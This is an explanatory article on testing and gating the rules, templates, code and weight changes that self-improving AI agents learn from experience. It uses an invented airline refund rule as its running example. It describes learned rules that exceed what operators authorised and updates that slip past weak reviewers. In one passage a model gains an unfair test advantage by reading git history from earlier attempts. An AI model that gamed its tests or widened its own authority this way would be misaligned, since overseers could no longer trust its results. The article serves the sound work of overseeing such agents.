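# Checking Self-Improving AI Systems Before Deployment: What Tests Can Show About Updates Learned from Experience

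## How an agent turns experience into lasting changes, and what checking them means

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An AI agent puts such a model in a loop with tools. The model reads a task, picks an action such as a mouse click or a database query, reads the result, and continues until it completes or abandons the task. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) normally stay fixed after release, so an agent that mishandles a request is liable to mishandle it again the next time. A self-improving agent uses records of its earlier work to change its later behaviour. Many researchers call such systems self-evolving agents, and the literature on them is already large. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety questions, draws on a pool of 683 papers.

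An *update* is one lasting change that an agent derives from experience: a new rule, a template, a skill, an edit to the prompt (the standing text that the model reads before each task), or a change to the weights. A person or a program can test an update and reject it before it goes live. Researchers have only begun to measure how much these tests can reveal. Most of the direct evidence comes from 2025 and 2026 preprints that use small benchmarks, and little of it has been independently replicated.

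### One turn of the cycle

In an invented example, an airline runs a service agent that chats with customers, looks up their bookings, and can cancel flights and pay refunds. A customer writes that she has broken her leg and cannot travel. The agent opens the booking, cancels it, refunds the fare and closes the chat. The platform behind the agent stores a *trace* of the run, which records what the agent saw, did and obtained. A *verifier*, which may be a program, a database check, a person or another language model, marks the run as a success because the booking was cancelled and the money reached the customer.

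After a few weeks, the store holds 12 successful cases of this kind. A language model, often the same one that drives the agent, reads the 12 traces and writes a lesson based on what they have in common: "when a customer gives a medical reason, cancel and refund without asking for documents". The platform saves the lesson as a *rule*, a stored instruction of the form "in this situation, do this". It could instead have saved a *template*, a stored sequence of steps for reuse on similar tasks (find the booking, cancel it, issue the refund, confirm by e-mail). When the next customer mentions an illness, a search over the store matches her message to the rule, the platform inserts the rule into the model's instructions, and the agent follows it.

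The rule applies to more situations than the 12 cases it was learned from, even though no step in this sequence looks like a mistake. In those cases the agent asked for no documents and no harm followed, but every customer was entitled to the money.

Chen and colleagues write the loop as a chain of states:

$$\mathcal{A}_t \rightarrow \tau_t \rightarrow f_t \rightarrow \Delta_t \rightarrow \delta_t^{\star} \rightarrow \mathcal{A}_{t+1}$$

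The agent in state $\mathcal{A}_t$ produces a trace $\tau_t$, which receives feedback $f_t$. A proposal step turns the trace and feedback into a set of possible updates $\Delta_t$. A selection step then picks one update, $\delta_t^{\star}$, or none, which determines the agent's next state. This notation separates writing a lesson from keeping it. The invented airline has a proposal step but so far no selection step, so the platform has kept whatever the model wrote.

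### What the early systems store

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way for an agent to learn without changing the model's weights. After a failed attempt, a model reads the trace and score and writes a short comment on what to do differently. The agent then retries the same task with the comment in its context. On ALFWorld, a suite of text-based household tasks, an agent using this method completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. The agent usually keeps one to three comments and uses them only when retrying the task they came from, so a bad comment does little lasting damage.

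*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced lessons that carry over from one task to another. Its agent keeps successful traces and a numbered list of general insights. A model compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or reads a batch of successes, and then adds, edits, upvotes or downvotes insights. Each new insight starts with a count of two, which later votes and edits change, and it is removed if the count falls to zero. Zhao and colleagues added the counts because even a successful run can be a poor example and lead to misleading insights. But the votes come from a model reading traces, and nobody measures how the agent performs with and without a given insight. For a new task, the agent retrieves only the most similar traces but receives the whole list of insights, so a bad insight reaches every later task until the model votes it down to zero.

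Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) introduced templates, which they call workflows, in *Agent Workflow Memory*. Each workflow contains a description of a goal and a series of steps, and each step records the state of the web page, the reasoning and the action. Placeholders replace specific details, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". In the version that learns while working, a language model judges whether a run succeeded, and if so, the system immediately adds the new workflow to memory. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, the agent solved 35.5%, compared with 23.5% for the agent it built on. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the method draws only on successes and cannot learn from failures or recoveries.

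*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also learns from failed runs. A language model sorts the runs into successes and failures without access to the right answers. Each memory item has a title, a one-sentence description and a body of advice, and new items join the store through what the paper calls "a simple addition operation". With Gemini 2.5 Flash, success on WebArena rose from 40.5% to 48.8%. A few weeks later, *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) described ACE, which keeps a "playbook" of short bullets. Each bullet has an identifier and counts of how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful. One component runs the tasks, another extracts lessons from the traces, and a third turns the lessons into small additions that ordinary code merges into the playbook.

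None of these five loops checks a new entry, before it takes effect, by rerunning tasks that the agent could already do. The published evaluations compare the agent with and without its memory, which is a fair way to show that a method works on average, but an average can hide losses. When Ouyang and colleagues ran Agent Workflow Memory as a comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised overall success from 40.5% to 44.1%, but success on tasks that span several websites fell from 10.3% to 3.4%, a drop of about two tasks in a tiny subset. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same method lowered overall success slightly, from 41.7% to 40.8%. Differences of this size may well be noise. Still, a team that stored workflows without making the comparison could not have told whether its agent had improved or got worse.

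### Text, code and weights

All of these systems store text. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts what can change into model, context, tools and architecture. A coarser division into text, code and weights is probably more useful to someone who has to approve an update, because the category determines how much they have to read and how easily they can restore the old behaviour.

A text update is a sentence or a page that anyone can read, and going back means restoring the old wording. Code updates take more effort to judge. In Kakade, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *POLARIS*, a small model with 7 billion parameters diagnoses its own failures, condenses them into a strategy, and writes a short patch to the program that steers it. The system checks that the patch has valid syntax and that the program still runs. Whether the agent now performs better emerges only in the next round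 of evaluation. The example patch that Kakade and colleagues print shows how wide that gap can be. It sends each step of an arithmetic solution back to the model for validation and adds a remark to the reasoning text when a step fails, but the number that the program returns is the one it had before the validation began. The patch runs, costs extra model calls, and cannot correct a wrong answer. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps rewritten versions of a coding agent on the strength of benchmark scores, also edits code.)

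Weight updates can't be read like text, so the evidence has to come from the system's behaviour. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), the agent's weights are edited each night, and an edit that passes a confirmation test becomes the baseline for the next night's comparison. Undoing a weight change also depends on having a saved copy of the earlier weights. Wang and Qi (2026) note in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* that if fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) overwrites the only copy, the platform has to generate a way to reverse the change and submit it to the same check that approved the mistake.

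### Why one wrong approval matters more than one wrong answer

If the airline's agent wrongly refunds one customer, the airline loses one fare. A learned rule is different because, as Chen and colleagues put it, "past events become future causes". Once the medical rule goes live, if 200 customers a month mention an illness, the agent will apply it 200 times a month until somebody notices.

Besides repeating the error, the rule produces evidence that appears to support it. Every refund under the rule leaves a trace that the verifier marks as a success, since the booking was due for cancellation and the money arrived. When the model next distils lessons, it finds hundreds of supporting cases where it once had 12, all of them produced by the rule. Real systems do build new entries on old ones. Wang and colleagues built an agent that first stored a workflow for finding a place by its name and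 later reused its opening steps in a longer workflow for looking up a zip code. They present this "snowball effect" as a strength, and it is one as long as the earlier workflow is sound. An error in that workflow would pass into the later one, and could remain there after someone deleted the original.

A single update can also wipe out earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues observed this in Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in which a model rewrites the entire memory at every step. At step 60 of a run on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps such as e-mail, the memory held 18,282 tokens (pieces of words) and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite shrank the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached without any memory. This is one case study, but the failure requires only that a model summarises its memory too heavily and that the system accepts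 the summary.

Updates can cause harm as they accumulate, even if each one passed a test. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents write rules for themselves and kept only the rules that passed a trial. In one configuration, AppWorld with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, they compared the agent with a copy that had no such rules. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.017 higher than the copy in the first quarter of the run and 0.016 lower in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that a long list of rules may compete for the model's attention or that the rules may give conflicting guidance, but their data do not show which explanation is right. Three of the five configurations they tracked over time trended upward, and every run used the same random seed,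 so the decline does not establish a general pattern.

### The parts of a check

Checking an update means comparing two versions of the same agent on the same cases and judging the update by a standard set beforehand. The terms for the parts of this comparison come from software testing and machine learning.

| Term | Meaning | At the invented airline |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | The version now in use | The service agent without the medical rule |
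| Candidate | The same system with the proposed update | The same agent with the medical rule |
| Replay set | A fixed collection of stored tasks or traces for comparing versions | Past customer requests, medical and otherwise |
| Regression suite | The part of the replay set that the incumbent handles correctly; it detects what an update breaks | Requests that the present agent already resolves as the airline wants |
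| Held-out set | Test cases that served neither to produce an update nor to choose among candidates | Requests that neither the distilling model nor the approver has used |
| Verifier | Whatever judges a run | A comparison of the final booking and refund records with the correct ones |
| Scorecard | The set of measures, with thresholds, for judging an update | Correct refunds, broken old cases, policy breaches, length of chat |
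| Acceptance gate | The rule that turns the scorecard into accept, reject or refer to a human | "Accept if correct refunds rise and no old case breaks; refer any rule that moves money" |
| False acceptance | Letting through an update that brings no improvement or does harm | The medical rule goes live and pays refunds that the airline does not owe |

The gate's third outcome is a refusal, which means the platform cannot decide on a change without a person. Wang and Qi distinguish this from a rejection, where the test shows that the change is worse. Their platform records each refusal along with the missing condition, so that a human can see what is waiting and why.

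No gate catches everything, and a little algebra shows how good it has to be. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) supposes that a share $\pi$ of proposed updates is beneficial, with an average gain $G$, and that the rest do harm, with an average loss $L$. The gate accepts beneficial updates with probability $\alpha$ and harmful ones with probability $\beta$. The agent then improves on average exactly when

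$$\pi \alpha G > (1-\pi)\beta L.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of proposed updates are beneficial and gain 3 points each, that the other 60% are harmful and lose 5 points each, and that the gate passes 90% of the beneficial ones. The left side is then 1.08 and the right side is $3\beta$, so the process produces a net gain as long as the gate passes fewer than 36% of the harmful updates. If a harmful update loses 20 points, the limit falls to 9%. The tolerable rate of false acceptance therefore depends on how much damage harmful updates do, which an approver seldom knows in advance. The inequality also adds up the effects of updates as if each acted alone, so it leaves out the interactions that Tayebati and colleagues suspect.

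### Four claims an approver may want shown

"The update passed" can mean several things, depending on which cases went into the test. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, make this explicit. They define the effect of a lesson on a group of $n$ cases as the average change in the verifier's score:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( s_i^{\text{candidate}} - s_i^{\text{incumbent}} \right)$$

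Here $s_i$ is the score on case $i$, measured once for the candidate, which has the lesson in its memory, and once for the incumbent, which does not. The effect is computed separately for four groups: the original episode and its neighbourhood, new cases of the intended kind, cases that only look similar, and tasks that the agent had solved before. A lesson can score well on one group and badly on another, and an approver who sees only an overall figure will miss the difference.

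The most basic claim is that *the update helps* with the problem it addresses. At the airline, this might mean that the candidate resolves more medical cancellations correctly than the incumbent, or does so in fewer messages. Rerunning the 12 cases that produced the rule is the easiest test but the least informative, because the rule summarises what worked in those cases.

An update that helps may still do damage elsewhere, so an approver will usually also want to see that *it breaks nothing*. If the present agent correctly asks for a doctor's letter on the fare types that require one, for example, the medical rule would stop it from doing so. Such conflicts are common. In the experiments of Tayebati and colleagues, the gate rejected 383 proposed rules because of stored cases, and 211 of these (55%) had fixed the failure that prompted them but degraded a case that previously worked. The gate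 checked at most two protected cases per round, so it may have missed other conflicts. Their frequency seems to vary with the kind of task. *SAGE* (2026) gives regression figures for a simple gate of 42.8% on the benchmark OfficeQA, 36.5% on LiveMath and 2.5% on ALFWorld. The claim that an update breaks nothing covers only the cases in the suite, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that interference with skills outside the test can go unnoticed.

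The claim that *the update carries over to new cases* needs a separate check, because the replay set holds only past cases. The airline's rule has to work for the next customer with a broken leg, but it must not apply when a customer mentions surgery while asking for a wheelchair, or wants to move a flight because of a dentist's appointment. In an exploratory study, Tang and colleagues found that many free-form lessons improved results on new cases of the intended kind but harmed results on cases that only looked similar. Broad, loosely worded lessons did more harm than specific ones, both to these similar-looking cases and to cases the agent had previously handled well. Narrowing the conditions of a harmful lesson could often keep its benefit. This suggests that "a medical reason" is a worryingly broad condition for the airline's rule, since it covers everything from a heart attack to a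 sick cousin.

Finally, an approver may want to know that *the agent stays safe*, which here includes staying within what its operator has authorised. Testing more cases will not show this if the verifier measures only whether the task succeeded. Chen and colleagues argue that success is evidence that an update is useful but does not authorise its wider reuse, and they describe how legitimate information becomes unsafe when an agent applies it beyond the conditions that made it valid. Each of the airline's 12 refunds was in order, but a rule based on them would give the agent standing permission to pay without proof, which nobody at the airline granted. A database check that looks for a cancelled booking and a completed refund would also pass a refund to a healthy customer who made up an illness, so the scorecard needs a separate measure for payments that break the airline's policy.

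## Reading the update before running it

It makes sense to read a text update before running it, because reading takes little effort. Anyone who knows the invented airline's refund policy will notice the problem with the words "without asking for documents" in the medical rule within seconds, and no test run would expose it more clearly. Weight updates are the only kind that can't be checked this way.

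### What a reviewer looks for

A reviewer can start by comparing the old and new text side by side, because a model that rewrites its own instructions may drop lines it wasn't asked to change. When Dynamic Cheatsheet's memory collapsed in a single rewrite, a word count would have been enough to detect it. Weakened rules are harder to spot than missing ones. If "ask for a doctor's letter on fares that require one" becomes "ask for a doctor's letter where appropriate", the line is still there but no longer makes asking mandatory for those fares.

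Some parts of an agent should not change, and a program can check that they haven't without understanding them. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot agent whose learned updates may alter task templates, context rules, routing and recovery policies, but may not weaken the "commit gate", which decides whether a step of the task counts as done. Comparing the files before and after an update would catch a direct edit to such a gate, but not a change elsewhere that bypasses it.

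A rule also has to state when it applies. In *SKILL-KD* (2026), the prompt for the model that curates the rules requires each one to be a single sentence with a trigger and an action. The trigger must describe a type of situation, not a particular file or room. A separate sentence explains to auditors why one run failed where another succeeded, but the agent sees only the rule. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), the model similarly stores a lesson only if it stays useful without the names, values, answers and wording of the original task.

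Both prompts guard against rules that are too narrow, whereas the airline's rule is too broad. "A medical reason" is a type of situation and mentions no particular customer, so the rule would probably pass both filters. A reviewer therefore has to try the reverse exercise as well, and look for a case that fits the trigger but in which the action would be wrong. The dentist's appointment is one. (A rule worded precisely enough for such a case to refute it is also easier to test later.)

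A reviewer can also compare the update with the rules already in the store. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts contradictions between an agent's memories and its skill files into factual, format, procedural and permission conflicts. For example, there is a format conflict if a memory records that the user wants one-sentence confirmations and a skill file requires a long structured report after every action. If the airline's written policy requires a doctor's letter, the medical rule creates a permission conflict, which matters much more.

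Software can find some of these problems without running the agent. *SimSkill* (2026), on an agent for traffic simulation, reports a "memory-lint" pass, named after the tools that scan source code for mistakes. It found one skill that pointed to the wrong entry and another that recommended an estimator in all cases but later explained when that estimator becomes unreliable. ExpeL gives the model a command for removing a rule that contradicts another, as the prompts reprinted in *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) show. *TellOnce* (2026), on coding agents that learn from their users' corrections, has a stricter rule for deletion. The system compares each new correction with the existing library and removes an old requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back.

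This work grows with the number of stored rules. In experiments by Tayebati and colleagues, one agent's store reached 70 rules. Comparing a new rule with each of those is manageable, but a conflict could also require the new rule and any two old ones together, and 70 rules form 2,415 pairs.

### A language model as reviewer

Since agents propose updates faster than people can read them, some systems have another model read them. The clearest example is SkillPivot, which improves an existing collection of written skills (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2026, *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey*). When the agent fails a task, SkillPivot estimates the step where the run went wrong, and a stronger model continues from there. If the stronger model succeeds, SkillPivot then compares the two endings and proposes a small change to the skill. An editing model applies the change to produce a tentative new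 text.

A reviewing model then compares the old and new versions and gives two scores between 0 and 1. The *no regression* score rates whether the new text preserves the old one's useful rules, unless there is a justification for deleting, weakening, overriding or contradicting them. The *generalizable rule* score rates whether the added guidance is a reusable principle rather than a patch for the cases that prompted it. The new version replaces the old skill if both scores are at least 0.5. Otherwise the old skill stays in use, and SkillPivot keeps the proposal only as a record.

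The agent does not attempt any task with the new text during this review. Feng and colleagues write that they later use their store of successful runs to test whether an update damages behaviour that worked, but the gate they describe takes only the two texts as input. "Regression" here means lost sentences, not lost abilities. The same model, Qwen3.5-397B, writes and reviews the updates, so a misconception that produced a bad rule may well survive the review.

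On ToolQA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, average success across six groups of 238 questions rose from 53.2% to 59.4% over six rounds of skill updates, with three runs per configuration. In the fourth round, the average barely changed (57.3% to 57.4%), but success on one group fell from 58.4% to 54.5%. This drop of about nine questions was several times the spread between repeated runs, though the group had recovered by the end. Feng and colleagues describe the review as part of the standard procedure, so it apparently did not prevent this loss.

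They also tried leaving the review out, which gave slightly higher accuracy in some groups. They argue that the review may reject useful changes early on but protects the collection from slow decay as updates accumulate. This is plausible, but comparing average accuracy with and without a reviewer does not show whether individual verdicts were right. An approver would want to know how many of the rejected texts would have done harm and how many of the accepted texts did harm.

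The airline's medical rule would probably pass this review because it leaves every old sentence in place and reads like a general principle. If the present agent asks for a doctor's letter because it looks up the fare conditions, and not because a stored rule requires it, the old text has no sentence about letters whose removal a reviewer could notice.

### Why the same words can lead to different behaviour

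A stored rule is an input that a model has to interpret each time it reads it. One model may count a sick cousin as "a medical reason" while another does not. Following the rule can also be optional. In *Auto-Dreamer*'s version of ReasoningBank, the introduction placed above retrieved memories includes the sentence "You can use it when you feel it's relevant".

The effect of an update can depend heavily on the model that reads it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, studied a system that rewrites the code around a coding agent's language model. They took the best agent the system had produced and swapped the model inside, leaving the rewritten code unchanged. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, the rewritten code raised success by 10 points with o3-mini, from 23.0% to 33.0%, and by 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%.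 Both effects were positive, but an approver could not have predicted their size from the code. Switching a platform to a new model also changes what its stored rules do, even though their text stays the same.

Retrieval adds further uncertainty, because a search over the store selects which rules the airline's agent receives. A customer who writes "I'm in hospital until Friday" may not trigger the medical rule, while a passenger who mentions surgery when asking for a wheelchair may. A new rule can also displace an old one from the search results. Suppose the platform inserts the five closest matches, and the rule about doctors' letters used to come fifth for messages about illness. If the medical rule now ranks first, the letter rule drops to sixth and the agent no longer receives it, even though a comparison of the old and new stores would show only the added rule.

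Rules can also combine badly without contradicting each other. Suppose the airline's store already holds the reasonable rule "before a customer accepts a cancellation fee, explain every way to avoid it". Once the medical rule is added, the agent may start telling healthy customers that they can avoid the fee by giving a medical reason. The agent would cause this harm by following both rules, so a reviewer looking for contradictions would not find the problem.

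### From proof of benefit to benchmark scores

If reading can't settle what an update will do, one might demand a proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out what this would involve. His machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code $p$, including the part that searches for proofs. Its aim is to maximise utility, for example the reward it expects from the present time $t$ to the end of its life $T$:

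$$u = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, \mathit{Env}\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $s$ is the state of the machine, $\mathit{Env}$ is the state of its environment, and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over how the environment responds. The machine searches through pairs, each consisting of a rewriting program and a proof. It makes a rewrite only after proving that rewriting now yields higher utility than leaving $p$ as it is. Leaving $p$ as it is includes the possibility of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that rewriting now has higher utility than waiting.

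As an acceptance gate, this would never accept a rewrite that lowers expected utility, provided that the axioms are true. The axioms have to describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards, and the machine's information about its environment. For the airline, that would mean formal statements about how often customers lie about their health. Schmidhuber also notes that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, even a machine with unlimited computing power must skip improvements whose benefit it cannot prove, and a machine with limited time and memory must skip many more.

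The Darwin Gödel Machine still rewrites its own code, but it doesn't require proof that a change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues argue that such proof is impossible in practice for most changes, since even an extra testing tool may help one setup and confuse another. Their system instead tests each new agent on coding tasks. An agent first gets 10 tasks that check whether it can still edit code, then 50 more if it passes. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two so far gets another 140. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run, the success rate on the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

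This is a much weaker standard than a proof, and the rule for keeping an agent is weaker still. Any agent that compiles and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Low-scoring agents are useful because better ones can descend from them, and the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two drops in score. This rule makes sense for a search in a sandbox, but a company needs a stricter one for what it deploys to customers. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an intermediate standard that replaces the proof with a statistical certificate of improvement on a specified measure.

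### Contracts that a program can enforce

Proof is still possible for claims more modest than that an agent is good. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent's outputs always satisfy a contract, which consists of a condition $\Phi$ on the input and a condition $\Psi$ that the output must meet whenever $\Phi$ holds. A language model writes the agent as a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the program must wrap every call to a model in a guard. The guard draws up to five answers from the model, checks each against a contract for that call, and returns the first that passes. If none passes, it runs a fallback, which is plain code that the verifier has already shown to satisfy the contract. For a call that must return a number between two bounds, the fallback moves the model's last answer to the nearest bound.

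The guarantee for the finished agent $f^*$ is

$$\varphi_{\mathcal{A}} \implies \forall x.\; \big(\Phi(x) \implies \Psi(x, f^*(x))\big).$$

The contract holds for all valid inputs, including those that no test set contains. It also holds for any setting of the model's weights, because the guard checks only the model's output. Later fine-tuning therefore cannot break it, even though nobody can read a weight update.

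The assumptions are in $\varphi_{\mathcal{A}}$. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the supplied components, including the checkers, meet their own contracts and always terminate. They also trust the tool that translates the verified program into Python. The proof covers only what is written in the contract.

One of their tests uses the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A checker compares each tool call with policies such as refund eligibility before the call goes through. All four agents below use the small model Qwen3-8B. Agent-C is a hand-built agent with the same checker.

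| Agent | Requests resolved | Policy violations |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13.2% | 68.4% |
| Agent-C | 39.4% | 0% |
| SEVerA without contracts | 44.7% | 25.5% |
| SEVerA | 52.6% | 0% |

Banerjee and colleagues used 10 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks for training and two as examples. That leaves only 38, so the gap in requests resolved between the last two rows is about three tasks. The finding of zero violations is more reliable because it follows from the proof if the assumptions hold. Under the contract, the agent had no violations but still failed to resolve nearly half of its customers' requests. The fallback supplied the final output in 21.6% of cases, and on its own it resolves just 5.4% of requests.

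The invented airline could use such a contract. If its fare conditions and booking records are in a database, a checker can block any refund on a fare that requires a doctor's letter unless the record holds one. The checker would block these refunds even if the medical rule were in the agent's instructions. However, the proof would cover only the checker around the refund tool, not the medical rule itself.

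Proving something about the rule is much harder because its condition requires interpretation. A contract needs a condition that a trusted program can evaluate, and no such program can tell from a chat message whether a customer has given a genuine medical reason. The airline could have a language model classify the messages, then prove that refunds go only to customers the model labels as ill, but this would not show that the labels are right. A verifier cannot check the model itself either. Banerjee and colleagues call the full verification of an agent program computationally intractable because it depends on components as large as language models.

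*TellOnce* handles this by compiling rules into checks on the agent's work where it can. The other rules remain "guidance-only", which means the agent sees them but nothing checks whether it follows them. The airline's medical rule would most likely be guidance-only, so somebody has to run the agent to find out what it does with the rule.

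## Building and running the regression suite

It is easy to count how many stored requests the airline's agent handles correctly with and without the medical rule. It is harder to choose cases that the rule could affect, and to distinguish damage done by the rule from the ordinary variation in an unchanged agent's results.

### Choosing the cases

An update can only break what already works, so the regression suite starts with archived successes. For the medical rule, these should include requests about illness on every type of fare, as well as requests unrelated to illness, because a new rule can displace an old one from the search results. Somebody has to check that each archived success was handled correctly, because the airline's verifier also passes refunds that the airline did not owe. If the suite copies these verdicts, a candidate that correctly denies those refunds will appear to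 have regressed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, recommends that two experts independently reach the same verdict on a case and that the team have a known solution that passes.

Past failures also go into the replay set, since they show whether an update helps. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. That can be enough for an agent early in development, because each change tends to have a large effect, but a mature agent may need more or harder cases. Once the agent passes a former failure reliably, the case can move into the regression suite. Anthropic's training material *continuous evals in ci* applies the same idea to incidents in live use. The team that owned the incident writes a test for it and keeps the test in the suite, which runs again whenever someone changes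 the agent's standing instructions or skills.

If the agent should act in every test, the suite will favour updates that make it act more often. Anthropic ran into this problem when testing web search in its chatbot, so it included both questions that call for a search (the weather) and questions that don't (who founded Apple). The tests of the medical rule should likewise include the wheelchair request, the dentist's appointment and the fare that requires a doctor's letter, as well as broken legs.

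Dangerous situations may be too rare to turn up in a sample of the archive, so someone has to add them by hand. Wang and colleagues' RegenHarness protocol for robot agents lists five kinds of case for its fixed regression set, and the airline could use a version of each.

| Kind of case | For the robot | For the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal task | Inspect the storage area and return | Cancel a refundable booking |
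| Stale evidence | Proof of arrival from an earlier attempt must not complete a later trip | A doctor's letter for last year's trip must not justify a new refund |
| Duplicate request | A command arrives twice, and the robot must move once | A customer sends the same message twice, and the airline must pay once |
| Interrupted run | The software restarts in the middle of a mission | The platform restarts between the cancellation and the refund |
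| Resource conflict | Two skills try to command the robot's base at once | The agent and an employee edit the same booking |

Under this protocol, a candidate replaces the incumbent only if it keeps the safety and evidence requirements intact, shows no regression on designated checks, improves a measure the team named beforehand, and receives authorisation. Wang and colleagues tested their robot on real missions but report no results for these criteria, so they are a sensible specification, but there is no evidence yet of what they catch.

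Most teams probably have too few cases of this kind. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8% of tests covered security, performance, resilience and similar requirements. It also points out that there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent test suite is large or varied enough. Ordinary software has measures such as the share of code lines that the tests execute, but an agent can run every line of its code and still meet only a fraction of the situations that matter.

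### Giving both versions the same start

A stored request includes the customer's message and everything else the right answer depends on, such as the booking record, the fare conditions, the date, and the rules in the agent's memory at the time. The team restores a copy of the records before every run and sends payments to a dummy account. Both versions use the same language model, tools and settings, so that the medical rule is the only difference between them. The candidate may ask a question that the real customer never answered. A second language model can play the customer, while scoring new decisions on a recorded conversation has its own problems.

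Data left over from one test run can affect the next. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of changes to a code project) from previous attempts. Leftover files or a shortage of computer memory can also make several runs fail together, so that one fault looks like many. Unless the team switches off a self-improving agent's learning or restores its memory after each run, lessons from the first case will influence the second, and the version under test will change during the test.

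### How much an unchanged agent varies

Two runs can end differently even from an identical start. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and a different word early in the run can lead to a different tool call and a different outcome. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

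*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation across 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, using three models and two sets of surrounding software. The share of tasks that the same agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the choice of words. A reported gain of 2 or 3 points from a single run may therefore be noise.

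The airline's suite has only 100 cases, so its scores are noisier. If its cases varied as much as those software repairs, and independently of one another, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become about 3.4 points on 100. The difference between two versions' scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points.

A team can measure the noise in its results by running the incumbent twice before comparing it with anything else. Suppose that 60 of the airline's cases always succeed, 20 always fail, and 20 succeed half the time. The incumbent then passes about 70 cases in each run, but about five of the unreliable cases that succeeded in the first run fail in the second, and about five that failed now succeed. A team that treated the second run as a new version would report about five regressions, even though the system had not changed.

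Chance can also spoil a suite while the team is still building it. If an agent handles a case only half the time, it may succeed when someone picks the case and then has an even chance of failing the next test. It is safer to admit a case only after several successes, and to record its success rate rather than a simple pass. Three successes in a row are still weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will pass all three trials about 42% of the time, by Anthropic's arithmetic.

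The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect the team wants to detect. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the experiment on the 500 software repairs implies that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs and a gain of 1 point about 36, since halving the effect quadruples the number of runs. *AgentAssay* (2026) assumes about 100 trials per scenario, so a suite of 50 scenarios needs 5,000 agent runs for each check. It proposes comparing compact summaries of the agents' behaviour instead of just passes and failures, and claims that this reduces the cost by a factor of 5 to 20 with the same error rates.

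### Nine fixed and five broken

Suppose the airline now runs both versions once on its 100 cases. The incumbent passes 70 and the candidate passes 74.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent passes** | 65 | 5 (broken) |
| **Incumbent fails** | 9 (fixed) | 21 |

Both versions worked on the same cases, so the team can compare them in pairs. The 86 cases with the same result for both versions say nothing about which version is better. McNemar's exact test uses only the other 14. If the rule had no effect, each of these would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5, in either direction, is

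$$p = 2 \times \frac{1}{2^{14}} \sum_{k=9}^{14} \binom{14}{k} = 2 \times \frac{3473}{16384} \approx 0.42.$$

An update with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven in about 42% of tests with 14 changed cases. Researchers conventionally look for a value of $p$ below 0.05, which here requires a split of 12 to 2 or better. The rule may still be useful. If it really fixed 9% of requests and broke 5%, the team would need roughly 700 test cases for an 80% chance of a significant result.

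The same totals could come from an update that fixed four cases and broke none, or from one that fixed 30 and broke 26. Those updates are very different for the customers and the airline, but an approver who sees only the totals will read either one as a gain of four.

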